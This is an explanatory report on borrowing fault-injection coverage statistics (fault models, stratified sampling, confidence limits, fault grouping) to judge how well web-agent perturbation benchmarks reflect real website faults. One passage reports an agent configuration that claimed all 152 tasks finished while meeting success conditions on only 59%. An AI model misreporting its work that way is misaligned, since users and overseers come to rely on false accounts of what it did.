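# Can fault-injection coverage methods make web-agent perturbation benchmarks representative of real interface faults?

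## Web agents, injected faults and what representative means

A web agent is an AI system that reads and operates web pages to carry out a task, such as booking a table or changing a delivery address. It uses the same buttons and forms as a person. Researchers measure web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a test of success. In a perturbation benchmark, they deliberately change the page, its behaviour or its network traffic, keep the task and success test the same, and measure how much worse the agent does. Because the benchmark's designers chose the changes, it is unclear what the score implies for real websites.

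Fault injection is an older practice of the same kind, in which engineers who build dependable computers introduce faults into a system on purpose and watch how it responds. *The Art of Fault Injection* (Benso and Di Carlo, 2011) explains that a dependable system may run for years between failures, so testers speed up the faults instead of waiting for them. Engineers first did this to hardware, with radiation and disturbed power supplies, according to *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection* (Natella, 2011). Later they used software to imitate hardware faults, and then programming mistakes. The field also developed statistical methods for estimating, from injected faults, what share of real faults a system will handle. Anyone who wants to use a benchmark score to draw conclusions about real websites has reason to borrow these methods.

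### One booking, run four ways

A web agent works in a loop. In Google's *Computer use* documentation, a program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns an action such as a click, a scroll or a keystroke. The program carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. In OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, the cycle repeats until the model returns no further actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* instructions add that the program should flag a failed action as an error. But a click that lands on a button counts as carried out even if the website does nothing with it, so the program doesn't flag it, and the model can learn of the problem only from the next view of the page.

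A web agent can view a page without a screenshot. *WebArena* (2023), a set of test websites, offered agents three versions of a page: the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the page's code arranged as a tree of elements; a screenshot; and the accessibility tree, a shorter version of the DOM that keeps the elements needed to display the contents. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a toolkit that supplies all three, along with any error message from the agent's last action.

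An example task for a web agent is "book a table for two on Friday at 7 pm". In a clean run, one with no perturbation, the agent opens the restaurant's page, picks the date and time, types a name and clicks Confirm. The site stores a reservation, and the success test checks for a stored reservation with the right date, time and party size.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs ten generated websites, one of them a restaurant reservation service, with layout, interaction and execution faults. For example, with the task unchanged, a layout fault could move the Confirm button to the other side of the page. An interaction fault could make a single click on Confirm only highlight it, so that submitting the form takes a double click. An execution fault could make the site drop the submission even though the agent clicked correctly.

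How much a perturbation affects an agent depends on what the agent can see. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes a text-based set-up in which the agent receives a list of visible, clickable controls, each with a short identifier, and clicks one by naming its identifier. Moving the Confirm button across the page changes almost nothing for that agent as long as the button stays visible, but an agent that clicks by screen coordinates has to find the button again.

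### From a fault to a failed booking

The words fault, error and failure have separate meanings in dependability engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error.

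Suppose a programmer's mistake disconnects the Confirm button when a visitor changes the date. The mistake is the fault, and it stays dormant until someone changes the date and puts the page in a wrong state, which is the error. When a click on Confirm then stores no reservation, the site has failed. Avizienis and colleagues treat one system's failure as an external fault for any other system that receives its service, which here includes the agent. The agent's record of the task may now contain a booking that does not exist, which is an error. If the agent tells the user that the table is booked, it has failed too.

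An interface fault is this middle link: a disturbance that reaches the agent through the website. It does harm only if the agent has a weakness that allows it to, which the 2004 taxonomy calls a vulnerability. For example, an agent will miss the dropped submission if it stops after the click instead of looking for a confirmation number. A perturbation score therefore depends on both the agent and the set of disturbances.

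### The four parts of an injection experiment

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes an injection experiment by four sets: faults, activations, readouts and measures. Faults are what the tester injects. Benso and Di Carlo specify each fault by its type, location and time, so "the site drops the submission" is incomplete until the tester adds "on the Confirm button, at the first click". Activations are the activity that triggers the fault, which for a web agent means the tasks and the route it takes through the pages. Readouts are the raw records, and measures are the figures the tester computes from them. A planned series of such runs is an injection campaign.

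When the system under test is an agent, the same injected fault can be activated in one run and not in another. A tester can feed the same inputs to a flight computer twice, but with a web agent the tester fixes only the task, and the agent may take a different route each time. For this reason, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each pairing of agent and task three times clean and three times perturbed in *RealGUINoise*, a benchmark of interface disturbances on websites and phones.

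How a benchmark measures success also matters. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) judged success from events logged by its test websites and separately recorded whether the agent claimed to have finished. One configuration declared all 152 tasks finished but met the success conditions on 59% of them. Scoring by the agent's closing message would have given that configuration a perfect score.

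Some runs don't measure fault handling because the agent never encounters the injected fault. If the tester disables the Cancel button and the agent never touches it, the booking succeeds without the agent handling any fault. Arlat and colleagues class an experiment whose fault never becomes active as non-significant when the aim is to measure how a system deals with active faults. A benchmark that includes such runs in its average will overstate how well the agent handles faults.

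For websites, the most important advice is how to fill the first two sets. Arlat and colleagues recommend statistically sampling both faults and activations from those expected in operation, to keep bias low. Benso and Di Carlo complain that engineers often choose faults to suit the tool at hand, and that the bit flip (a change in the value of one stored binary digit) is popular partly because it is the easiest fault to inject. They admit to having made most of the mistakes on their list. Web researchers face a similar temptation, since a script that shifts a button is easier to write than one that reproduces a half-finished database update.

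### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is the quantity that the statistics estimate, and the word has at least three uses.

*Fault-tolerance coverage* is the probability that a system handles a fault, given that one has occurred. *Assumption coverage* is the probability that a fault occurring in real use belongs to the fault model, which is the set of fault types, places, times and durations that the experiment can inject. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish the two because a system can mishandle a fault that its designers foresaw or meet one that they never considered.

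Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that of every 100 faults on real booking sites, 40 are dropped submissions, 30 are displaced controls, 10 are changed click rules and 20 are expired logins. A benchmark injects every type except expired logins, so its assumption coverage is 80%. The agent under test handles 50% of the dropped submissions, 90% of the displaced controls and 20% of the changed click rules. It therefore handles 49 of the 80 faults the benchmark covers, or 61%. If the benchmark runs each type equally often and averages the results, its score will be 53%. If the real sites instead had 10 displaced controls and 30 changed click rules, the same agent would handle 35 of the 80, or 44%.

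Nothing in the benchmark shows which of these figures is right, and the 20 expired logins add further uncertainty. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) describes assumption coverage as an upper bound on dependability, which leaves only a small remainder for cases where a system does well although the assumptions have failed. That is sensible for a railway controller, but a web agent that meets an unexpected login page may log in again. The remainder could therefore be large for agents, and someone would have to measure it.

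In its third sense, coverage is the share of the fault model that a campaign exercised. *ProFIPy* (2020), a tool that injects bugs into programs, does a "coverage analysis" of this kind. It runs the program once without faults, notes which injection points the run reaches, and drops the others from the plan. *Checkpoint Placement for Systematic Fault-Injection Campaigns* (2023) defines the total for hardware faults as one possible fault for every bit of information at every time step of a fault-free run. A booking might have three fault types, ten controls and eight actions, or 240 combinations, so a campaign that tries 60 of them has exercised a quarter of its model.

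This figure is the easiest to raise and the least informative about real sites. A team with enough computing time could test all 240 combinations and still not know how often any of them happens on a real site. The other two kinds of coverage depend on those frequencies, which extra runs can't supply. A fault space drawn up only from clean runs will also miss any controls that an agent reaches only after a fault. For example, an agent that meets a dropped submission may go back, reload the page or open the help section.

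### What an injected fault has to match

Natella defines representativeness as the ability of the injected faults and inputs to represent those the system will encounter in operation. For websites, it helps to assess the type, frequency, location, duration and effect of faults separately, because a benchmark can represent some of these well and others badly.

Type concerns whether a fault occurs in real interfaces at all. Real sites do drop submissions, but it is less clear whether ordinary buttons ever start to require a double click. Frequency covers both the fault profile, which lists the fault types with the relative frequency of each, and how often any fault occurs. A benchmark that drops every third submission may use a real fault type at a rate that no restaurant would tolerate on its site. Agents also encounter more faults on long tasks than on short ones because long tasks have greater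 exposure, meaning they take more actions.

Benso and Di Carlo warn that sampling fault locations uniformly gives each one the same weight in the results, however much the system uses it. On a booking site, a link in the page footer would count as much as the Confirm button. Weighting locations by use would address this, but it would not account for where bugs survive development, which Natella says depends on how complex the code is and how thoroughly people tested it. A restaurant's form for parties of twelve gets little use or testing, so it may well hold more of the surviving faults than the ordinary booking form, which gets constant use and probably constant testing.

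How an agent should respond to a fault depends on how long the fault lasts. If a submission fails once and works the next time, an agent that simply clicks again has handled the fault. If the form stays broken for an hour, an agent that keeps clicking will fail for the whole hour. Injection tools have tended to favour brief faults because, as Benso and Di Carlo explain, a tool imitating a lasting fault must keep the faulty state in place and prevent the system from overwriting it.

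Effect is what the fault does once it is active. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares ways of injecting bugs into the cloud software OpenStack, contrasts a change that stops a service from starting with a small defect that lets the service keep running while an inconsistent state spreads. Both are bugs in the code, but they test different things. A booking page that fails to load is visibly broken, while one that accepts a booking for Friday but stores it as Saturday shows no sign of the error.

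Web perturbations mostly imitate the effects of faults without their causes. For example, the benchmark discards a click even though no server is overloaded. Natella distrusts this approach in software testing because it is hard to trace an injected wrong state back to any particular defect that would produce it. The objection is weaker for web agents, which see only the interface and never the server. But it still partly applies, because a real overload may also slow neighbouring pages and bring up error banners, which an agent could use to work out that it should wait.

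Benchmark designers may also choose a stress profile, a demanding mix of faults, without claiming that it matches real frequencies. Benso and Di Carlo consider hand-picked cases mandatory for exposing design flaws and random selection necessary for rating how a system behaves in the presence of faults. Results from hand-picked cases are misleading if read as a rating.

### Whether a redesign is a fault

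The examples so far involve broken websites, but often the website works. In one pair of tasks from Emelyanov and colleagues, a rail booking site has a pop-up calendar in one version and a plain date field in the other. The request and the success condition are identical. With the calendar, the agent clicks a day on a grid; with the plain field, it has to convert "4 October 2026" into the numeric format the field requires. Both versions work as designed, but an agent that has learned to look for a calendar may fail on the plain field.

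A redesign that stops agents but not people can reasonably be called a fault. Avizienis and colleagues judge failure by the system's function rather than its written specification, so a site can meet its specification and still fail its users. One of their fault categories covers deliberate, well-meant decisions that people recognise as faults only after something has gone wrong. They also allow for failures that some users perceive and others do not, which fits a date field that people can fill in and agents cannot. Wu and colleagues' definition of noise supports a similar conclusion, since it covers any outside disturbance, injected or natural, that interferes with the agent, and a redesign can do that.

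The argument against calling the date field a fault depends on the taxonomy's definition of function as what the system is intended to do. The railway intended to sell tickets through a date field, and it does. If the agent cannot use the field, the weakness is in the agent, and nobody at the railway will repair anything.

There are practical reasons to keep malfunctions and redesigns apart. A malfunction lasts until someone fixes it, while a redesign lasts until the next one. Evidence of malfunctions is in outage reports and error logs, while evidence of redesigns is in successive versions of a site. A pooled rate would combine two largely unrelated processes. Agent researchers have both grouped and separated them. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) lists page code that changes between loads, A/B tests (in which a site shows different visitors different versions) and servers that slow down under load in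 a single sentence about noise, though it tests delays and code changes separately. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) pairs versions or themes of a site for one kind of test and uses separate modules to disturb the page or the agent's actions while the agent is working.

This report treats an intended redesign as an interface change and keeps its results separate from those for malfunctions. The page alone does not always show which of the two occurred. A Confirm button can move because a designer moved it or because a late-loading advertisement pushed it down, and the two screenshots may be identical. Classifying the event requires knowing its cause, which a benchmark that only moves buttons does not specify.

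This report does not cover attacks, because an attacker can study an agent and pick the disturbance it handles worst, which makes past frequencies a poor guide to the next attack. Failed submissions and shifting layouts are not selected to exploit an agent's weaknesses, so it at least makes sense to speak of their rate. Wu and colleagues likewise confine their benchmark to non-adversarial noise and treat hidden instructions to the agent and manipulative page designs as a separate field.

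To use an agent's score under injected faults to estimate how many real faults it would handle, researchers need to know enough about the type, frequency, location, duration and effect of real layout, interaction and execution faults. The evidence has to settle whether anyone can learn that much.

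## Statistical theory: what a coverage estimate requires

Fault-tolerance coverage entered reliability engineering in 1969, when Bouricius, Carter and Schneider included it in their models of self-repairing computers. A spare processor keeps a computer running only if the computer detects the fault and switches over correctly. Some single faults can usually stop even a duplicated system, which is meant to survive any one fault. Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, showed that even a small number of these uncovered faults may severely reduce reliability.

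These models needed a value for coverage, and fault injection became a way to measure it. Arlat and colleagues estimated coverage from injected faults and combined it with the rate at which faults occur. Research published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the same approach to the digital controls of nuclear plants. Arlat and colleagues left for later the problem of how to adjust the estimate when some groups of faults occur more often than others. Powell, Martins, Arlat and Crouzet addressed it in *Estimators for fault tolerance coverage evaluation* (1995), which studies random sampling from all faults and separate sampling from groups of faults.

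### Coverage as a weighted sum

Whether a system handles a fault depends on what the system is doing at the time, so the basic unit is a pair: one fault f and one activity a. Let p(f, a) be the probability that a fault in real use takes the form of this pair, and let y(f, a) be 1 if the system handles it and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is then

C = Σ p(f, a) × y(f, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs in the fault model.

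Suppose a restaurant's site has only four pairs of fault and task. Dropped submissions during ordinary bookings make up 50% of all faults, and dropped submissions during bookings for twelve make up 20%. Displaced buttons during ordinary bookings make up another 20%, and displaced buttons during bookings for twelve make up 10%. The agent handles both faults during ordinary bookings but neither during bookings for twelve, so its coverage is 50% + 20% = 70%.

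Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, stress that coverage is normally an average of this kind, over cases that are each 0 or 1. A web agent may handle the same pair on one attempt and fail on the next, so y becomes a probability between 0 and 1. The rest of the formula stays the same.

The tester also has to decide what counts as handling a fault. Arlat and colleagues treat coverage as a function of time, C(t), the probability that the system has dealt with the fault by time t. Every experiment has to end, and a system that would have recovered later counts as a failure, so their estimate is always somewhat pessimistic. In *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Dugan and Trivedi (1989) found that trying to recover from an error as if it were temporary can make a system less reliable. A web agent that clicks Confirm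 again after a slow response may book two tables, and the success test should count that as a failure.

### Estimating coverage from a random sample

Suppose a tester draws n pairs at random, each with its real probability p(f, a), and the system handles N of them. Each run succeeds with probability C, because the sum above adds up the chance of drawing each pair and succeeding on it. The simple estimator of coverage, N/n, therefore equals C on average.

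A single run that succeeds with probability C has variance C(1 − C). The average of n independent runs has variance C(1 − C)/n. If n is large and C is not too close to 0 or 1, the estimate follows a normal distribution fairly closely, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

N/n ± 1.96 × √(C(1 − C)/n),

with N/n standing in for the unknown C. If the tester repeated the whole campaign many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true coverage. At a coverage of 78%, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 264 runs and a margin of 1 point takes about 6,600, since a margin five times smaller needs 25 times as many runs.

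Arlat and colleagues applied this to Delta-4, a fault-tolerant network of computers. They forced the pins of chips on one network board to 0 or 1 in almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks of machine time. On the final version, 4,019 experiments activated the fault and the system failed to tolerate 18, so the estimated coverage was 99.55%, with 95% limits of 99.34% and 99.70%. A system's failure rate depends on the share of faults it doesn't handle, which is 0.66% at the lower limit and 0.30% at the upper, a more than twofold difference. In the more optimistic of their two models, the network would run between 800 and 4,000 times as long as a single node before failing.

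The limits are also asymmetric, at 0.21 points below the estimate and 0.15 above, whereas the normal formula would put them 0.21 points away on each side. The normal curve is a rough fit with only 18 failures and a bad fit with fewer.

The proof that N/n is right on average assumes that each pair is drawn with its real probability. Arlat and colleagues injected mostly intermittent faults because they judged these to be the most likely in hardware. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for any error in that judgement.

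### Weighting faults by stratum

A tester who can't draw faults at their real frequencies can often still inject each type at will. Stratified sampling suits this situation. The tester divides the fault model into strata, classes that don't overlap and together make up the whole, and samples each one separately. If stratum k accounts for a share w of real faults, written w_k, and the system handles N_k of the n_k faults injected from it, the estimate is

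Ĉ = Σ w_k × N_k/n_k.

Runs in different strata are independent, so the variances of the weighted stratum estimates add. Multiplying an estimate by w_k multiplies its variance by w_k², so the variance of the overall estimate is Σ w_k² × C_k(1 − C_k)/n_k. Within each stratum, the tester still has to draw pairs in realistic proportions, or the estimate of C_k can be biased.

The table works through an invented agent, with 100 runs in each of three strata.

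| Stratum | Share of real faults | Coverage | Contribution to overall coverage | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced controls | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.000441 |
| Dropped submissions | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.000096 |
| Changed click rules | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.000021 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.78 | 0.000558 |

The square root of the total variance is 0.0236, so the agent handles 78% of faults, with a 95% margin of about 4.6 points. Averaging the three strata equally would give 60%, with a margin of 4.8 points. That interval, from about 55% to 65%, would exclude the true value. Ten times as many runs would shrink the margin to 1.5 points, but the interval would still be centered around 60%.

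So far the weights have been treated as exact, but the tester has to estimate them, usually by classifying a sample of recorded faults. With m records drawn at random from real faults, uncertainty in the weights adds about (Σ w_k C_k² − C²)/m to the variance of the coverage estimate. In the example the numerator is 0.648 − 0.608, or about 0.040. With 50 records the added variance is 0.0008, which is more than the variance from all 300 runs, and the margin grows from 4.6 to about 7.2 points. Past a certain point, classifying another fifty real faults improves the estimate more than running the agent another few hundred times.

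The added term disappears if the agent handles every stratum equally well, since it then doesn't matter how common each one is. A tester can compare coverage across strata before collecting any field data. If it runs from 85% to 90%, the total must fall within that range whatever the weights are. In the example it runs from 30% to 90%, so the total could be anywhere between those figures, depending on the weights.

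### Dividing a fixed number of runs

The variance is lowest when the 300 runs are divided so that n_k is proportional to w_k × √(C_k(1 − C_k)), rather than equally among strata. This rule is called Neyman allocation. Adding one run to stratum k lowers the variance by about w_k² × C_k(1 − C_k)/n_k². Under Neyman allocation, this reduction is the same in every stratum, so moving a run from one stratum to another would not help. The rule gives more runs to strata that are common or where the outcome is hard to predict.

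| Division of 300 runs | Displaced controls | Dropped submissions | Changed click rules | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Proportional to share of faults | 210 | 60 | 30 | 4.1 |
| Neyman | 178 | 83 | 39 | 4.0 |

A simple random sample of 300 faults would have a margin of 4.7 points. *Stratified Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that stratified estimates usually have a lower variance than simple ones, but the gain here is small. The Neyman division barely improves on proportional division, and it requires a pilot run to guess each stratum's coverage in advance. Equal numbers still make sense for a tester who wants a separate estimate for each fault type. For changed click rules alone, increasing the number of runs from 30 to 100 reduces the margin from 16 points to 9.

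Sometimes the tester can't tell which stratum a fault belongs to until after drawing it. *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959) describes several plans for this case. The sampler can draw the whole sample, classify it, and then either keep every unit or discard units from some strata until the stratum sizes match the Neyman ratios. Another plan draws units one at a time until every stratum has its quota. If classifying a fault takes much less work than running the agent on it, it makes sense to classify many faults and run the agent on only a few of them.

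### When no run fails

If the system handles all n injected faults, the normal formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. An upper limit on the failure rate can instead be calculated directly. If the true probability of failure is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Values of q that make this chance less than 5% are implausible, so the upper limit is the q for which (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives q ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred failure-free runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and supporting a coverage of 99.9% takes about 3,000 failure-free runs.

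The limit is harder to calculate when there are strata, because it depends on how the runs are divided among them. Suppose the tester does 100 runs in each of the three strata in the example and sees no failures. These results are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3% among displaced controls and none elsewhere. Displaced controls are 70% of real faults, so the limit on the overall failure rate is about 2.1%. If the tester had divided the 300 runs in proportion to the weights, the limit would have been 1%, the same as for 300 runs without strata.

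This calculation uses a confidence region, which is the set of combinations of stratum coverages that the results don't rule out. The tester then finds the lowest overall coverage in the set. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996) used such regions in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* because they doubted the normal approximation for systems with high coverage. They compared three statistics for deciding which combinations to rule out. Only one, a vectorial statistic, was practical to compute. It was often more conservative than the other two, so the limit it gives is safe but often looser than theirs.

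Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, added Bayesian methods, which begin with a distribution of plausible coverages and update it with the results. For one stratum the update is simple. If every coverage from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, 100 runs without a failure give an upper limit of 2.9% on the failure rate, almost the same as the earlier limit. For a weighted sum of several strata the updated distribution is hard to calculate exactly, so Cukier and colleagues calculated its moments (mean, variance and so on) and used them to fit a curve from a standard family, the Pearson distributions.

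These refinements matter for strata where an agent almost never fails, and for any claim that it is reliable enough to run unsupervised. They are unlikely to matter much for an agent that fails on a fifth of the faults it faces, because the normal approximation is adequate at that rate.

### Sampling in stages and grouping faults

Drawing every pair independently can take a lot of work, because each run may need a new task and a new starting state. In the 1990s, reliability researchers developed multi-stage sampling for this problem. The tester might first draw a set of inputs, then several injection times for each input, then several locations for each time.

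This saving makes the estimate less precise, because runs that share an input tend to turn out alike. Suppose a tester spends 300 runs on 10 tasks with 30 faults each, and coverage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Differences between tasks then contribute 0.01/10 = 0.001 to the variance of the estimate. Variation within tasks adds only about 0.0005, because it is divided by all 300 runs. The margin of error is 7.7 points, compared with 4.7 for 300 independently drawn task-fault pairs. More faults per task would hardly help, because ten tasks are too few to represent the tasks that people give the agent.

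Testers can also save runs by grouping faults that must have the same effect. Wang, Trivedi and colleagues explain in *The impact of fault expansion on the interval estimate for fault detection coverage* that a statistically useful estimate otherwise takes a huge number of injections. In *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation*, Smith, Johnson and colleagues (1997) proposed expanding each injected fault into the full set of faults equivalent to it, so that one experiment gives the result for all of them.

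In computer memory, a bit flip has the same effect whenever it occurs between a program writing a value and later reading it. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, illustrate this with 9 bits over 12 processor cycles, or 108 possible faults. Only 8 experiments are necessary, each representing 7 equivalent faults. The other 52 faults need no experiments because the program overwrites the affected bits or never reads them. For one of their real test programs, grouping equivalent faults cut about 150 million possible faults to 19,553 experiments without losing information.

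When calculating coverage, the tester has to weight each experiment by the number of faults in its group. If 4 of the 8 experiments fail, and those 4 represent 28 of the 108 faults, coverage is 74%. Without the weights, it would come out as 50%. In Schirmeier and colleagues' real programs, leaving out the weights lowered the coverage figure by 9 to 33 percentage points. A related mistake is to sample at random from the list of groups, which gives a group of two faults the same chance of selection as a group of two million. Schirmeier and colleagues recommend drawing from the full list of faults, running one experiment for all the draws that land in the same group, and counting every draw.

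Grouping can also make a result look more certain than it is. A tester who runs 20 faults and expands each into 50 equivalents counts 1,000 outcomes from only 20 runs. At a coverage of 78%, treating these outcomes as independent gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. The actual margin is about 18 points if the 20 groups are only a small part of the fault model.

For websites, the larger risk is that faults in the same group aren't equivalent. A tester might group a disconnected Confirm button with a server that discards the form, because both leave the booking unstored. But an agent that reloads the page could recover from the disconnected button and still fail when the server discards the form. Processor designers can prove that two bit flips have the same effect, but no such proof is available for an agent that may react to any difference on the page. One run also isn't enough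 to establish the result for a group when the agent behaves differently from one attempt to the next.

### Faults outside the model

All these estimates concern faults that the tester can inject. The upper bound that Powell describes comes from a formula that also takes in the rest. It multiplies the probability that a system works when the assumptions hold by the probability that they hold, and then adds the remainder. In terms of coverage, with A for assumption coverage and H for the share of outside faults that the system handles,

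overall coverage = A × C + (1 − A) × H.

The campaign provides no information about H, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose 20% of real faults lie outside the model in the worked example. The agent handles 78% of the faults inside the model, which is 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.624 of all real faults. If it handles none of the faults outside the model (H = 0), overall coverage is 0.624, and if it handles all of them (H = 1), coverage is 0.824.

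Sampling error widens this range further. The margin of 4.6 points on the 78% becomes 3.7 points after multiplying by 0.8, so with 300 runs the overall coverage could lie between about 0.59 and 0.86. Even with unlimited runs, the range would be 0.624 to 0.824, and only evidence about the outside faults can narrow those 20 points.

The tester can get such evidence by widening the model. If expired logins make up the missing 20%, and the agent handles half of them, overall coverage is 0.724. Powell's 1992 paper, which Freiling and Armknecht call seminal in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, ordered failure modes from narrow assumptions to broad ones. Broadening an assumption can never lower its coverage, because every case that fits the narrow version also fits the broad one. But it can make the design problem harder. To tolerate one faulty unit, a system needs two units if faulty ones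 simply stop, and four if they may do anything.

A broader fault model takes a web tester more effort. A failed submission that shows an error message is easy to inject. But a model that covers any failed submission also has to include duplicate bookings, wrong dates and confirmations for tables that don't exist, and nobody can list every way a submission can fail.

Assumption coverage is itself an estimate. If a tester checks 50 randomly chosen records of real faults and all 50 fit the model, then by the 3/n rule, up to about 6% of real faults could still lie outside it. Unrecorded faults may fit less well, since people mostly record the kinds they know how to recognise.

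### The same faults under a different workload

Coverage can change with a program's input even when faults are chosen the same way. Folkesson and Karlsson, in *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, flipped bits inside Thor, a processor for use in space, while it sorted seven numbers. They tried 25 of the 5,040 possible starting orders and injected 4,000 faults for each. The share of faults that led to undetected wrong results was 7.80% for one order (95% margin ±0.94 points) and 13.67% for another (±1.10 points). The program, the processor and the way of choosing faults were the same throughout, so the difference came from the starting order. Ayatolahi (2021), in *Towards Accurate Estimation of Error Sensitivity in Computer Systems*, later found that the input had a significant effect in most of the programs tested.

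Coverage depends on the input partly because different inputs make a program spend its time in different blocks of code. Some blocks are more vulnerable than others, and an input that keeps the processor in a vulnerable block for longer raises the failure rate. Folkesson and Karlsson measured each block once, then predicted coverage for a new input from how often it ran each block. They could tell inputs with high, medium and low coverage apart, but the predicted values were not very accurate. A booking agent presumably has vulnerable stages too, such as the final submission, and a task with three forms to submit will expose it at that stage three times.

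In principle the solution is another weighted sum, with each input's coverage weighted by how often the input occurs in real use. Folkesson and Karlsson point out that these frequencies are hard to establish for many applications, and that there can be far too many inputs to test. They suggest a manageable selection based on educated guesses.

Popov and Strigini identify a subtler mistake in this sum, which is weighting by each type of task's share of tasks instead of its share of faults. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are short and half are long. A fault occurs in 1% of short tasks, and the agent handles 90% of those faults. A fault occurs in 9% of long tasks, and the agent handles 50% of those. Weighting by share of tasks gives a coverage of 70%. But 90% of the faults occur in long tasks, so the true coverage is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%. The error can go in either direction, so the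 task-weighted figure can't be relied on as a lower or upper bound.

They conclude that a change in the faults or the workload can, in principle, move coverage to any value between 0 and 1, because the new setting might contain only pairs that the system handles or only pairs that it doesn't. They consider these extremes unlikely, but they object that reports of coverage experiments usually give no argument for why the figure should apply in a different setting.

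Engineers can sometimes show that injected faults occur in the same proportions as real ones. To test a computer's resistance to cosmic rays, for example, they can expose it to stronger radiation of the same mix, spread over the chip in the same way. Faults then arrive faster but in the same proportions, so the coverage estimate should carry over as long as faults don't arrive so fast that they overlap. No physical process keeps the proportions right when a tester writes scripts to disturb web pages, so the tester has to justify them with data about real sites.

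### Why a higher percentage can mean more failures

Even a correct coverage figure can mislead someone who uses it to choose between two systems. Schirmeier and colleagues show this with a tiny program that prints "Hi". It runs for 8 processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so there are 128 possible single-bit flips. Of these, 48 spoil the output, so coverage is 62.5%. They then add four instructions that do nothing, which lengthens the run to 12 cycles and raises the number of possible faults to 192. The 64 added faults are all harmless, so coverage rises to 75%, but the program is no safer because the same 48 faults still spoil its output.

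Leaving out faults that never become active, as Arlat and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem. Schirmeier and colleagues replace the idle instructions with ones that read the memory and then discard the value. The extra faults now count as active, and coverage is 75% again.

Protecting a program against faults can raise its coverage and still make it more likely to fail. Adding checksums and duplicate data to a test program called SYNC2 raised its coverage from 87.07% to 98.76%, but also made it run about 32 times as long and use nearly twice as much memory. The number of possible faults that caused a failure rose from 85.5 million to 502 million, so the protected version was more than five times as likely to fail in a given run. On another program, BIN_SEM2, the same protection barely changed the running time and cut the number of faults that caused a failure by a factor of about 1,600.

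Their remedy is to compare absolute numbers of failures. Let w now stand for the number of possible faults in a run, F for the number that cause a failure, and g for the tiny probability that any one of them occurs. The probability that a fault strikes during the run is about g × w, and the probability that it then causes a failure is F/w. Multiplying the two gives a failure probability of about g × F, so w cancels out. Two versions of a program on the same hardware share g, so the ratio of their failure probabilities is the ratio of their F values. A tester who has only sampled the faults can estimate F by multiplying the share of sampled faults that caused a failure by w.

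The derivation holds only if every possible fault is equally likely and two faults in one run are very rare. Both assumptions are reasonable for memory. Schirmeier and colleagues put the chance of a single fault during a one-second run using a mebibyte of memory at about 1 in 7.5 trillion.

The objection holds for web agents, but the remedy needs changing. Suppose a site produces one fault per thousand actions. A quick agent books a table in 10 actions and handles 80% of the faults it meets. A hesitant agent takes 30 actions, many of them needless scrolls and page views, and handles 90%. Over 10,000 bookings, the quick agent meets about 100 faults and fails on 20, while the hesitant agent meets about 300 and fails on 30, despite its better coverage. A benchmark that injects one fault into every run would rank the hesitant agent first, because it gives both agents the same exposure.

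Counting harmful faults isn't enough, though, because web faults are not equally likely. A dropped submission and a displaced footer link would each add one to F, however often each occurs. The tester instead has to multiply the number of faults of each type that the agent meets per task by the share it fails to handle, then add up the results. This works as long as two faults rarely hit the same task. If they often do, the tester also has to inject combinations of faults.

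A tester comparing two agents needs only the relative rates of the fault types and the number of chances each agent gives them to occur, because any factor common to both agents cancels. Predicting how many bookings will fail also requires the absolute rates. Given the objection, coverage can therefore still be one input to a reliability estimate, which is how Arlat and colleagues used it, but it cannot serve as a score by itself.

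Popov and Strigini also question ranking software products by injected faults. Injecting a bug into a product creates an altered copy, and the best product may yield the worst set of copies. Web testers partly avoid this problem because they inject faults into the site and can show every agent the same broken page. But their choice of which pages to break can favour one agent over another just as easily.

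## Software experiments: how injected faults compare with real ones

A coverage estimate requires injected faults that resemble real ones, and for hardware, flipping a bit was often good enough. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (Natella, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports that simulations of processor and memory faults, such as those from electromagnetic interference, showed that their most frequent effect is a flipped bit. Engineers could therefore flip bits with a program instead of physically disturbing the chip.

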